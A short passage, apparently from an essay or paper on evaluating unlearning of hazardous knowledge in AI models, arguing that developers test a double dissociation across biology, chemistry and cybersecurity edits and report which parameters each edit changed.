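Testing for a double dissociation often takes almost no extra work. A developer who wants to reduce hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity can make one experimental model for each field and give all three the same tests, as Das and Roy did. The developer can do this even if the final product combines the edits.

The objection fails if the developer also claims that hacking has its own machinery, or argues from such machinery that untested skills must be safe, because those claims need a second edit that removes another skill and spares hacking. Teuber also required the two injuries to be in different places, though Davies notes that cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this condition from their definition. Developers can easily restore it by reporting which parameters each edit changed. If both edits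 changed mostly the same parameters, the opposite losses would be weaker evidence that the skills have separate locations, although the skills could still use different directions within the same parts.
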